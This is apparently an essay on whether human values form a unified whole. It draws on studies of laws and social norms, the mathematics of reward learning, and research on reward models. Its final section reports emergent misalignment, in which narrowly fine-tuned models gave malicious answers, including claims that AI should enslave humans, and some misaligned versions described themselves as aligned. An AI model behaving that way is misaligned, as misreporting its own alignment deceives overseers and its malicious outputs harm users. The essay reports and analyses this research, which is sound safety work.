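A law can also match the values of some citizens better than those of others. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) studied 1,779 policy issues between 1981 and 2002, according to The Journalist's Resource. They compared the proposals that became policy with the preferences of middle-income Americans, Americans with incomes near the top, and organised interest groups. They found that economic elites and business groups had substantial independent influence, while average citizens had little or none.

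Bashir (2015) replied that Gilens and Page's statistical model probably underestimates the influence of average citizens. Middle-income and rich Americans mostly want the same things, so the model has few cases from which to estimate each group's separate influence. When the two groups disagreed, each got its way about equally often. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found only 185 issues on which majorities of the two groups disagreed. The rich got their way on 53% of these and middle-income Americans on 47%.

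Gilens and Page answered that people who get what they want only because the rich want it too have no power of their own. That is a serious objection to calling the system democratic, but it matters less for inferring people's values from laws, because on the nine-tenths of issues where the groups agree, a policy that follows the preferences of the rich also matches those of the middle. The bigger obstacle is that laws change slowly. Gilens and Page found that even when 80% of the public wanted a change in national policy, it happened only about 43% of the time, so laws partly reflect what earlier majorities or elites wanted.

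### Ploughs and the slave trade

Some economists think attitudes can preserve the distant past as well as laws do. In *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) tested the old idea that plough farming shaped gender roles. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing, so men in plough societies worked the fields while women worked at home, and people came to see this as natural. They found that descendants of those societies now hold less equal views about gender, and fewer of the women work outside the home or enter politics.

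Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon (2011) made a similar argument about trust in Africa. During the slave trade, people could be sold by neighbours and even relatives, so suspicion was sensible. In surveys taken about a century after the trade ended, members of the ethnic groups that had lost the most people trusted others less.

If these results are right, the values people hold today partly reflect circumstances that no longer exist. But neighbouring places resemble each other in almost everything, including climate, religion, income and attitudes, so two unrelated things that vary smoothly across a map will often correlate by chance. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) simulated 250 towns with unrelated "historical" and "modern" variables. The usual test should give a significant result in about 5% of such simulations, but it did so in 38%.

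They then retested a leading result from each of 30 studies. The table gives p-values, the probability of seeing a relation at least as strong as the observed one if no real relation existed. The middle column allows for simple geographical trends, and the last column allows for more complicated trends and for similarity between neighbours.

| Study | Original method | Simple trends added | Full correction |
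|---|---|---|---|
| Plough and gender roles | below 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.18 |
| Slave trade and mistrust | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.58 |
| Legal origins | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.11 |

After the correction, only two of the 30 results still had p-values below the conventional threshold of 0.05. Conley and Kelly say this doesn't disprove the other 28, since the effects may be real but impossible to measure with such data. The correction also weakens the evidence for legal origins, one of the best-known arguments that law is inherited.

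Studying migrants partly avoids the problem. *On the Origins of Gender Roles* compares children of immigrants who were all born and raised in the same country, and those whose ancestors used the plough still had less equal beliefs about gender. *Persistence* (2023), a review that replicates seven of these studies, describes this as the best kind of test, because the families now live mixed together and face the same laws. But this kind of test can't separate what parents teach from what they pass on genetically, and the plough result was no longer statistically significant after the review corrected for the number of outcomes tested. Across the seven studies, a difference of one standard deviation in the historical event predicted a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations in the modern outcome. That is about 8% of the variation, so even if every study is right, nobody could work out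 a society's history from its attitudes, or its attitudes from its history.

### Attitudes that follow the law

Germany is a shorter and cleaner case. From 1949 to 1990 its two states had very different economic systems, and the East Germans had not chosen theirs. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, found that after reunification East Germans wanted more redistribution and more state intervention than West Germans did, even after allowing for what each person stood to gain. The difference was largest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. NBER's *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* quotes two possible reasons, that schools had taught the virtues of communism or that people had got used to a large public sector.

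Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln expected the gap to close within one or two generations. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* reports that it still existed 27 years after reunification and was closing more slowly than before. Germans born after 1990 had apparently learned some of their attitudes from their parents.

Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann (2020) objected that the two regions were never alike. The East had a larger working class before the Second World War, and about a fifth of its population left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, presumably including many who liked communism least. The class difference and the migration probably account for some of the gap, but they explain less well why it grew with the number of years a person had spent under the regime.

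If institutions can shape values, laws and attitudes will agree even when the law didn't originally express anyone's values. Suppose a hundred countries each toss a coin to choose between state and private pensions, and a generation later 70% of people in every country prefer the system they grew up with. Law and majority opinion now match in all hundred countries, even though nobody's values influenced the law. Anyone who knows a country's law can work out its majority opinion, and vice versa, so the coin toss meets both conditions for a natural latent. People's preference for their own system may still be sincere, as may an East German's belief in redistribution. To find out whether the law or the values came first, a researcher has to know what people thought before the law existed, or wait for someone to change the law from outside.

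Attitudes don't always change soon after the law does. Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck surveyed Americans before and after the Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015. After the ruling, people thought that more of their fellow citizens supported same-sex marriage, but their own opinions hadn't changed.

### A norm that most men privately rejected

Such beliefs can keep a practice going on their own. In early 2018, only 4% of young married men in a national Saudi survey had a wife who worked outside the home. By custom, husbands usually had the final say on whether their wives worked. Many employers still asked for a male guardian's permission, though the law had stopped requiring it in 2011. An observer might reasonably have concluded that Saudi men valued keeping women at home.

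Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, surveyed 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. The men met in groups of 30 from the same area, and a typical participant knew about half of the others in his group. In the anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The men then guessed how many others in the room had agreed, with a reward for accuracy, and about three-quarters guessed too low.

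The researchers told half of the men the true number. Each man then chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of those who hadn't heard the number, 23% chose the service, and hearing it raised that share by nine percentage points. The whole increase came from men who had guessed too low. Three to five months later, 16% of the men who had heard the number said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the rest. The study was too small to show whether more wives had found work.

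The men might have given the answer they thought a researcher wanted, so Bursztyn and colleagues ran a separate national survey of about 1,500 men. When asked directly, 82% agreed with the statement. Some of the others saw a list of policies and reported only how many they supported, so nobody could tell which ones. Half the lists also included women's work, and the average count for those lists was higher by enough to imply 80% support. Among about 300 women who had applied to do telephone surveys from home, learning of the 82% figure raised the share who chose better-paid interviewing in shopping malls from 18% to 33%.

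Each husband could therefore uphold a rule he disagreed with because he expected the others to judge him, while they expected him to judge them. The rule belongs to what Wentworth calls goodness, and it differed from what most of these men valued. It persisted partly because they rarely talked about it. Men who often discussed the subject with friends and relatives had much more accurate beliefs about what others thought.

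But agreeing that women should be allowed to work is different from wanting one's own wife to. *A Family of Norms* (Alkhuzam, Incekara-Hafalir and Wang, 2023) surveyed 477 students at a university in Riyadh. They too supported women's right to work and underestimated how many others did. Yet only 14% of the men and 23% of the women rejected the statement that family life suffers when a mother has a full-time job, and the students guessed one another's views on this fairly well. This fits the several-latents view, since a man can value both his wife's freedom and a mother's time at home. It may also help explain why about two-thirds of the men in Riyadh took the gift card even after learning how many others supported women's right to work.

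In the Riyadh experiment, hearing that others supported working women might have changed some men's own values, but the researchers didn't ask for their opinions again. Boltz, Bustelo and colleagues did ask in a similar experiment with 1,732 couples in Bogotá, reported in *Norms Behind Closed Doors* (2026). Correcting people's beliefs about their neighbours and partners left their own attitudes almost unchanged, but men became more likely to put their wives forward for a career course instead of themselves.

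People make this mistake in many countries. Bursztyn, Cappelen and colleagues (2023), in *How Are Gender Norms Perceived?*, surveyed 66,214 people in 60 countries. A majority in every country supported women's freedom to work, and people in every country underestimated that support. In the countries where women were already most equal, people overestimated support for giving women priority for leadership jobs. A government in one of those countries could adopt such a policy while sincerely believing that it had more public support than it did.

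### Murder, mileage rates and adultery

Durkheim's distinction suggests that criminal law should resemble shared values most closely. Nearly every legal system forbids killing fellow members of the society or stealing from them, and people largely agree about how bad such acts are. Peter Rossi and colleagues (1974) asked 200 adults in Baltimore to rate the seriousness of 140 offences. On average, respondents rated the planned killing of a policeman most serious and being drunk in public least serious. The average ratings of black and white respondents correlated at about 0.9.

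Averages can make people look more unanimous than they are. If any two people's ratings correlated at only 0.10, the averages of two groups of 100 would correlate at 0.92, by the Spearman-Brown formula. Paul Robinson and Robert Kurzban (2007) therefore compared individuals' rankings of 24 short descriptions of crimes by how much punishment each deserved. Agreement was about 0.95, where 1 means that everyone gives the same ranking. It was strongest for violence, theft and cheating in a transaction, and weaker for matters such as drugs and prostitution.

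Someone who reads that a country punishes murder more severely than shoplifting can be fairly sure its people approve, but learns very little about them because the same is true of almost any other country. The prohibitions that best match shared values are the least useful for learning how one society's values differ from another's, or how Ruth would weigh honesty against loyalty.

Tax rules vary much more, but most of the variation has little to do with anyone's values. In 2011 the British government set the amount an employer could pay tax-free for business travel by car at 45 pence a mile, and left it there for over a decade while the price of petrol rose and fell. Ruth applies this figure every week. The rule against lying about the miles reflects something she cares about, but 45 pence is just a number that officials chose and nobody got round to changing. A tax system's broad outline,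 such as whether the rich pay a larger share of their income, may reveal more about people's values, although it is also what interest groups fight over hardest.

Unenforced statutes can mislead in a different way. Adultery was a crime in New York from 1907 until 2024, but prosecutors had charged only about a dozen people with it since the early 1970s. About nine in ten Americans still tell pollsters that affairs are morally wrong, but the public had stopped wanting the police involved. Nay's definition of law includes systematic enforcement, so a machine trained as he proposes could detect that the arrests had stopped. A machine trained only on the statute would infer that New Yorkers wanted adulterers jailed.

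## What a value learner infers: the mathematics

A value learner is an algorithm that infers what people want from their choices, ratings, words or records. It usually produces a reward function, which gives each outcome or action a number, and engineers then train a system to get higher numbers. The algorithm will produce a reward function for anybody, including someone whose values change with the situation or who has no settled preference. So we need to know what the numbers represent in those cases.

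### Demonstrations and comparisons

Some value learners work from demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, taught a simulated car to drive without specifying how to weigh a safe distance against staying in a particular lane. They described each situation by a list of features, such as the lane and the distance to the nearest car, and assumed that the driver's reward was a weighted sum of these features. Their algorithm looks for weights under which the human driver does better than every policy it has produced so far. It then works out the best policy for those weights and repeats the search with that policy included. It stops when there are no weights under which the human does clearly better than all of its policies.

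Researchers call inferring a reward function from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds the behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, studied the problem for people who behave optimally. Many later methods assume instead that people choose better actions more often than worse ones, but sometimes make mistakes.

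Other learners work from comparisons. A person sees two options, such as two replies from a chatbot, and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that she picks A over B as

P(A over B) = exp(u(A)) / (exp(u(A)) + exp(u(B)))

where u is the reward and exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If A and B have equal rewards, she picks each half the time. If A's reward is one point higher, she picks A 73% of the time, and if it is three points higher, 95% of the time. The learner chooses the rewards that make her recorded choices most probable.

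### One reward for home and work

Suppose Ruth has an AI assistant that drafts messages to people who have made small mistakes with money. Draft A lets the mistake pass, B points it out politely, and C formally demands repayment. Ruth makes 60% of her comparisons between drafts at home, thinking of friends, and ranks A over B over C. She makes the other 40% at work, where she ranks B over C over A. All pairs come up equally often, and the learner's data doesn't record where she made each comparison.

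| Comparison | Ruth's choices | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

Adding up each draft's two win rates gives 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 for A, 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 for B and 0.4 + 0 = 0.4 for C. The best-fitting rewards are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. An assistant that maximises this reward will send B everywhere, even at home, where Ruth always prefers A. This also goes against the majority of her choices, since A beats each of the other drafts in most comparisons.

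B comes first because, at the best fit, each draft's predicted wins must add up to its recorded wins. A draft with a higher reward always has more predicted wins, so the rewards must rank the drafts in the same order as the win totals. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this in general for hidden context, their term for anything that affects people's answers but isn't given to the learner. They show that the learner then ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that here gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third. Ruth's rankings give the drafts averages of 1.2, 1.4 and 0.4 points, the same as the win totals.

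The result depends on choices that have nothing to do with Ruth's values. If the designers had never offered C, A would have beaten B by 60% to 40%. If she had made more than two-thirds of her comparisons at home, A would have come first even with C on the list.

The designers can fix this by adding one input that records whether Ruth is at home or at work. The learner can then fit a separate reward for each place. The win totals are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C at home, and 0 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C at work, so the learner recovers both of her orderings.

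Without that input, the designers may notice that the model fits badly, but they can't tell why. The choices would look the same if Ruth shared the account with a stricter colleague, or if her answers depended on her mood. If the two rankings came from different people, those who like A best would also have a reason to lie. By ranking B last instead of second, they would reduce B's total to 0.8 and raise C's to 1.0, so A would win with 1.2.

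Comparisons also don't show how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on paying for college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for poor students, so the chatbot learns not to mention the grants, even though a few users badly need to know about them. Suppose 80% of users lose one point from reading about the grants and 20% gain ten. The average gain is 1.2 points, but four out of five comparisons favor leaving the grants out. No method can always recover such averages from comparisons alone. The standard method does rank options by their average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, but Ruth's workplace lowers A and raises C.

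### Separating wants from mistakes

If Ruth doesn't save for retirement but says she wants to, a friend may conclude that she is bad at planning, and a cynic may conclude that she doesn't really want to save. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no one can tell from behaviour alone who is right. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, which is compatible with any reward function because some planner would always produce that behaviour from it.

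When explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. They find that several absurd explanations are simple by this measure.

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and does whatever Ruth does | Zero for everything | She wants nothing |
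| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Ruth does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does and never errs |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Ruth does, 0 for anything else | She hates everything she does |
| A realistic planner, reversed | A realistic reward, reversed | She pursues the opposite of her real values, backwards |

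The first three explanations need little more than a description of Ruth's behaviour, which any explanation has to include. The reversed one is only two minus signs longer than the realistic one, but a machine that adopted its reward would work against everything Ruth wants. A realistic explanation is probably longer than the first three because it has to specify the strength of each of her biases, such as how far an arbitrary number shifts what she will pay for chocolates. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally but don't prove it. Their results apply only to programming languages they consider reasonable, because the choice of language affects which program is shortest.

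Watching Ruth in more situations won't help, because all these explanations fit whatever she does. Asking her won't either, since talking is also behaviour, and some planner would make her say the opposite of what she wants. An observer has to assume something about how what people want relates to what they do, for example that people usually mean what they say when they are calm. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They think people must already share many of them, because we often agree about when someone is being irrational.

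The theorem also applies to someone with perfectly unified values, so it isn't evidence that Ruth lacks them. But it confirms the earlier worry that a defender of the unified view can explain away any behaviour as a mistake.

### What extra assumptions buy

Suppose designers assume that Ruth slips in a particular way, choosing each action with a probability that rises with its long-term value, as in the Bradley-Terry model. That assumption rules out the absurd explanations in the table. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, showed that even unlimited data would leave some uncertainty about her reward, because two kinds of change to it would not affect her behaviour.

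One kind adds rewards that cancel out over time, such as points that Ruth receives on entering the office and gives back with interest on leaving. The other kind changes the rewards of particular outcomes while keeping their average the same. Suppose 90% of mileage claims without a receipt are honest and the rest are padded, and Ruth's behaviour implies that approving a claim like this is worth 8 points on average and rejecting it is worth 5. Approving an honest claim might be worth 10 and approving a padded one −10, since 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. Or both might be worth 8 because she doesn't mind padding.

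In Ruth's present office, a machine using either reward function will approve the claims, as she would. In an office where half the claims are padded, approval is worth 0 points under the first function but still 8 under the second, so the machine will reject them only if it uses the first. Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this pattern is general. Under the usual assumptions about how people err, the remaining ambiguity about the reward function does no harm in the environment where the machine learned, but nobody can guarantee that the learned function will work in a new environment.

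Collecting data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity if the person has the same reward function in all of them. The unified view implies that she does, but on the context-indexed view, data from a second environment may reflect a different reward function.

People's slips can show how strong a preference is. If Ruth picks one option 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model implies a gap of one point, whereas perfectly consistent choices would reveal only the order. Skalse and colleagues point out that this inference relies heavily on the slips having exactly the form the model assumes. When Ruth compared the drafts, she never slipped, and the 60% rate at which she chose A depended only on where she was. A learner that saw only A and B would infer a weak preference for A, of about 0.4 points, when she firmly prefers A at home and B at work.

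Skalse and Abate find that slightly misjudging how much a person discounts the future, or how her actions affect the world, can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. For example, a learner that overestimates Ruth's patience may infer from her small pension contributions that she hardly cares about her old age. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments in which more accurate models of human error improved the inferred reward. Known quirks of choice, such as preference reversals, are therefore useful to anyone designing a value learner.

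### Whether complex values would take too long to learn

Zarncke (2026), in *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, argues that evolution compressed human motivation into a small number of channels, which would make values easier to learn. If values varied along a thousand independent dimensions, he thinks learning them would take an impossible number of examples. Compression that loses detail would also make people inconsistent, so he thinks inconsistency may be a good sign for value learning, although people often assume that consistent values would be easier to learn.

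His figures come from a theorem by Abbeel and Ng. Their algorithm will perform nearly as well as the expert if the number of demonstrations, m, satisfies

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

Here k is the number of features, ε is the tolerated shortfall in total reward, and δ is the chance of failure. The discount factor γ is the weight given to a reward that comes one step later, so a value near 1 means a long horizon. Zarncke sets ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05. The table shows his figures, recomputed, and those from a later bound in Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007). It omits smaller sources of error.

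| Features (k) | Discount factor (γ) | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.2 million | 1.1 million |
| 1,000 | 0.9 | 212 million | 1.9 million |
| 10 | 0.99 | 120 million | 108 million |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 21.2 billion | 191 million |

Zarncke reports that complex values require at least 20 billion demonstrations and that simple ones require fewer by a factor of about 200. His arithmetic is right (the exact factor is 177), but he calls these numbers of demonstrations "necessary", whereas Abbeel and Ng prove only that they are sufficient, so fewer may be enough.

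Syed and Schapire's bound on the number of demonstrations grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so going from ten features to a thousand less than doubles it. They believe their analysis also applies to Abbeel and Ng's original algorithm. In Abbeel and Ng's experiments, a few demonstrations brought the algorithm close to the expert's performance on a task with 64 features, although the formula gives about a billion with Zarncke's settings. The algorithm also learned to imitate each of five driving styles from two minutes of driving.

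The tolerance of 0.1 is also only a tenth of one percent, not the 10% that Zarncke states, because with a discount factor of 0.99 the total reward can reach 100. With a true 10% tolerance, the original formula gives about 2.1 million demonstrations for a thousand features and 12,000 for ten.

To show that complex values are unlearnable, someone would have to prove that every method needs a huge number of examples. The theorem is also about matching an expert's performance, and Abbeel and Ng say their algorithm may never recover the expert's true reward. So imitating Ruth may take far fewer examples than Zarncke fears, but some questions about her values would remain unanswered however many demonstrations the learner saw.

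Zarncke also proposes a test that doesn't depend on the bound. If values have only about ten dimensions, a learner's predictions should improve quickly at first and then level off after around 150 comparisons, by his estimate. For k dimensions, he expects the leveling off to come somewhere between k log k and k² comparisons, up to an unknown constant. Ignoring the constant, that range is about 23 to 100 for ten dimensions and about 6,900 to a million for a thousand. The test could therefore distinguish very simple values from very complex ones, but not ten dimensions from twenty.

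Predictions can level off for other reasons, such as random slips that no learner can predict. They might also level off because every question came from the same context. A learner trained only on Ruth's comparisons at home would soon stop improving, then fail to predict her comparisons at work. A better test would check predictions in contexts the learner hadn't trained on.

Some of Zarncke's readers questioned whether values would be simple just because they had few dimensions. A machine might represent goodness by a single number, as it might represent how much something resembles an elephant, but the elephant number would mean nothing to an alien who had never heard of elephants. Similarly, even if Ruth's values differed from other people's in only ten ways, a machine could still need a lot of background knowledge to understand any of them.

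### When the learner shapes the preference

So far, we have assumed that Ruth's preferences exist before the learner asks about them. On the construction view, many of them form while she is using the learner. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that the learner then helps produce the signals it learns from. In their model, a person's next preferences depend on her current preferences and beliefs, the state of the world, what the learner does, and how its designers present the options.

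Pólya's urn, a standard example in probability, shows how misleading the resulting data could be. Suppose Ruth has read one article about gardening and one about politics. A news app chooses each new article at random, and the chance that it is about gardening equals gardening's share of what she has read so far. Her tastes shift to match her reading. After thousands of articles, the share hardly changes, and the app's records might show a steady 80% preference for gardening, which predicts her choices well. But at the start every final share was equally likely, and if she began again, she might end up at 30%.

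An accurate, stable prediction is therefore weak evidence that a preference existed before the learner did. Developers could test whether it did by giving similar new users different articles at first. If the users' tastes already existed, the early differences should fade as each user returns to what she likes. Real people are surely less pliable than Ruth in this example. In the experiment on imaginary job offers, students' ratings mostly returned to their earlier level soon after the decision. Kanwal and Tran describe abstract values as relatively persistent, so the problem is probably worse for tastes in news than for values such as honesty.

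If preferences change, designers have to decide which ones count. Kanwal and Tran discuss work by Carroll and colleagues, who found that existing methods already make this choice implicitly. Learning from demonstrations favours the preferences a person had early on, while training on people's ratings favours those they have after using the system. Carroll and colleagues suggest a cautious rule that allows only policies at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every preference the person might come to have. Kanwal and Tran object that a system following this rule would often do nothing.

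Kanwal and Tran propose instead that a system should help people within certain limits. One limit is that the person Ruth becomes must not look back and clearly prefer another course that was readily available. This would rule out a system that leaves her full of regret, but not one that changes her so thoroughly that she approves of the change. The choice-blindness experiments showed that people will sometimes defend an answer they never gave, so approval afterwards can't be the only safeguard. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation, but they present their mathematics as a sketch for others to develop.

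### Design options

Designers can give the learner the context as an input without accepting the context-indexed view. If Ruth has the same values everywhere, the rewards learned for home and work will be similar, and dividing the data will only have made learning less efficient. The designers still have to decide which contexts to record, because too many would leave few comparisons in each. The assistant also needs a way to handle mixed cases, such as a message to a friend who works in Ruth's office.

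When nobody has recorded the context, the learner can estimate a range of rewards for each option instead of one number. Siththaranjan and colleagues developed methods for this and found that the methods could detect when a set of chatbot ratings mixed two different standards. Designers can tell from a wide range that something unrecorded affects people's answers, but not what it is. A cautious assistant could then choose the option whose worst case is least bad. For Ruth that is B, which is never her last choice. The assistant would avoid her worst option in both places, but it still wouldn't send her favourite when she is at home.

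A machine could also learn the norms of a role, such as what a payroll assistant should do when it finds an error. It would then point out mistakes at work because the job requires it, whatever Ruth prefers among friends. Kanwal and Tran describe such a proposal, which represents norms, roles and obligations explicitly, but say it lacks a way to train a system to follow them. Norms can also differ from what people want, as they did for the husbands in Riyadh, so a machine that learned only norms might help preserve a rule that most people privately reject.

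Finally, the assistant could show Ruth that she lets mistakes pass at home but not at work, and ask whether she means to. She might say that friends and employees deserve different treatment, or that she has been too hard on her staff. Either way, she would be saying which of her choices, if any, were mistakes, which is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs. But the question could influence her answer, especially if the assistant describes one habit as kind and the other as strict. As with the deliberative polls, designers could check for this by varying the order of the examples between users and asking again months later.

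## What AI models have learned from human data

Developers usually start building a chatbot with pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. They later adjust its replies, often with a reward model, a value learner trained on people's ratings to score replies. If human writing and ratings all express one set of values, models that learned from different parts of this data should arrive at similar values, just as two people who each see many rolls of the same die arrive at similar estimates of its bias.

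What a language model has learned about people's values is different from how the model itself tends to act. A novelist can describe a murderer's motives without sharing them, and a model can predict what a cruel person would say while giving kind advice itself. What the model has learned about people bears more directly on whether Ruth's values form a whole. Its own tendencies are mainly useful as a second example of something that learned from rewards and may or may not have unified values.

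### Splitting ratings into components

A reward model usually gives each reply a single score. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looks for separate preferences behind that score. The researchers took 550,000 pairs of replies in which a person or an AI model had marked the better one. A language model turned each reply into a list of 2,048 numbers, and the researchers subtracted the rejected reply's list from the preferred reply's. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences varied most, then the direction with the next most variation, and so on. Each direction can serve as a separate reward.

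The first direction did about as well overall as an ordinary reward model. Others were better suited to particular qualities. One was 96% accurate on humour and entertainment, compared with 69% for the ordinary model. Luo and colleagues also combined 100 directions, weighting more heavily those that best fitted five sample choices. The combination was 90% accurate across five qualities, such as humour and scientific rigour, compared with 71% for the ordinary model. Adding more directions hardly helped, and most of the best ones were among the first 40.

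*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* cites this result as a sign that values have few dimensions. But 100 random directions, weighted in the same way, were right 85% of the time, achieving nearly three-quarters of the improvement. With a larger language model, the better of two kinds of random direction still achieved about a third of the improvement. So some of the gain came from fitting weights to the sample choices, whatever the directions were. The test "users" were also categories of taste, such as liking funny replies, not real people. The study is therefore better evidence of how replies differ than of how many values one person has.

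In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model list reasons for choosing each option in everyday moral dilemmas and condense them into ten named dimensions, including moral integrity, social harmony, tradition and privacy. These accounted for 15% of the variation between options. For chatbot replies, 15 named dimensions accounted for only 6%. These percentages don't measure the share of people's choices that the dimensions explain, because much of the variation between options is in details nobody cares about, such as whether the friend in a dilemma is called Tom or Sam.

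To test that, 153 people each judged 20 dilemmas. A model restricted to the ten named dimensions predicted held-out choices 8 percentage points more accurately than one restricted to ten random directions. In a similar study of films, some participants could confirm or delete the model's guesses about their tastes. They preferred the resulting profile, but it predicted their choices no better. As in the choice-blindness experiments, people's approval of a description of their preferences was a poor guide to its accuracy.

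In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for differences between replies that a person could put into words, such as using emojis or refusing a request. They extracted 32 features from each of seven sets of ratings, and about four of the 32 applied to a typical pair of replies. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, a closely related paper, reports that just five to ten such features account for much of what predicts ratings in six sets.

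| Study | Components | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 100 of 2,048 directions | 90% of test choices right, against 71% for a single reward |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues, moral dilemmas | 10 named dimensions | 15% of the variation between options |
| Wojtowicz and colleagues, chatbot replies | 15 named dimensions | 6% of the variation between options |
| Movva and colleagues | 32 features | 67% of a reward model's advantage over guessing |

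A short list of features can therefore predict ratings fairly well, but many of them describe how replies look and sound. Raters consistently liked direct answers and structured formatting. In the one dataset where Movva and colleagues could compare individual raters, people differed most over whether they preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists. Someone could predict such ratings accurately without knowing how the raters would weigh honesty against loyalty.

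### When sets of ratings disagree

Most of the preferences Movva and colleagues found were specific to one set of ratings, and some reversed between sets. Users of LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, voted against replies that refused a request, often choosing toxic replies instead. Raters in another set, HH-RLHF, preferred replies that deflected unethical requests. Reddit users preferred replies with jokes, but HH-RLHF raters preferred replies without them.

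The two datasets came from different people, who may have had different tastes in jokes. The context-indexed view would explain the difference if the same person liked jokes on Reddit but disliked them when rating an assistant. Testing this would require the same people to give ratings in both settings.

The choice of replies also limits what we can learn from ratings. Raters for two of the sets had the same instruction, to start conversations about values. In one set, 21 language models wrote the replies, which differed mostly in tone and in whether they answered at all. In the other, a single model wrote four replies with instructions to express diverse values, and these differed more in content. There, emphasising sustainability lowered a reply's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, even though 75% of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues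 think this happened because sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model trained on these ratings could easily misrepresent the raters as not caring about nature.

Reward models trained on the same ratings can still differ. Developers build a reward model on top of an existing language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared those built on Meta's Llama with those built on Google's Gemma. One question was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and a Llama-based one to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same ratings. The underlying language models differed in the same way before they had learned from any ratings.

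Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs of reward models. With 77,000 ratings, the gap between models built on Llama and Gemma narrowed early on but never closed. About 100,000 ratings seemed enough to overcome it, but models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. The narrowing suggests that the ratings contained common information. But few people rating chatbot replies have to choose between love and freedom, so the ratings may not have settled which matters more, and the models may have kept their earlier leanings.

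Some developers no longer look for one reward function that suits everybody. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) assume that all users share a small set of reward functions and differ only in the weight they give each. A new user then has to rate only a few replies for the system to estimate their weights. This is close to the several-latents view, with fixed weights for each person.

### One fault that spreads to others

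In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained language models to write insecure code. The models then gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects, even asserting that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists later experiments that produced it by training models on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. The paper also describes studies that found similar directions inside different misaligned models. A direction is a pattern of internal activity whose strength researchers can measure with one number. Other work suggests that a model may learn to misbehave broadly more easily than it learns to misbehave on only one subject.

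A reader of *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* inferred that models have a general concept of evil, covering everything from bad code to support for Hitler, and that one or a few directions control it. Models would presumably have learned such a concept from human writing. If so, people's judgements of very different acts must have something in common.

A later paper, *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), found that models' answers became less evil as questions moved further from the data that had caused the misalignment. Distance had no consistent effect in four ordinary models instructed to act evil, with correlations ranging from −0.66 to 0.69. This difference counts against the idea that narrow training switches on a general evil character. The training could still strengthen a general direction, but more for questions similar to its data than for distant ones.

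Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, trained separate versions of a model on six narrow faults. Some versions gave harmful answers and described themselves as misaligned, while others gave harmful answers but identified themselves as aligned AI systems. A researcher who only asked these latter versions about themselves would have missed the change in their behavior.

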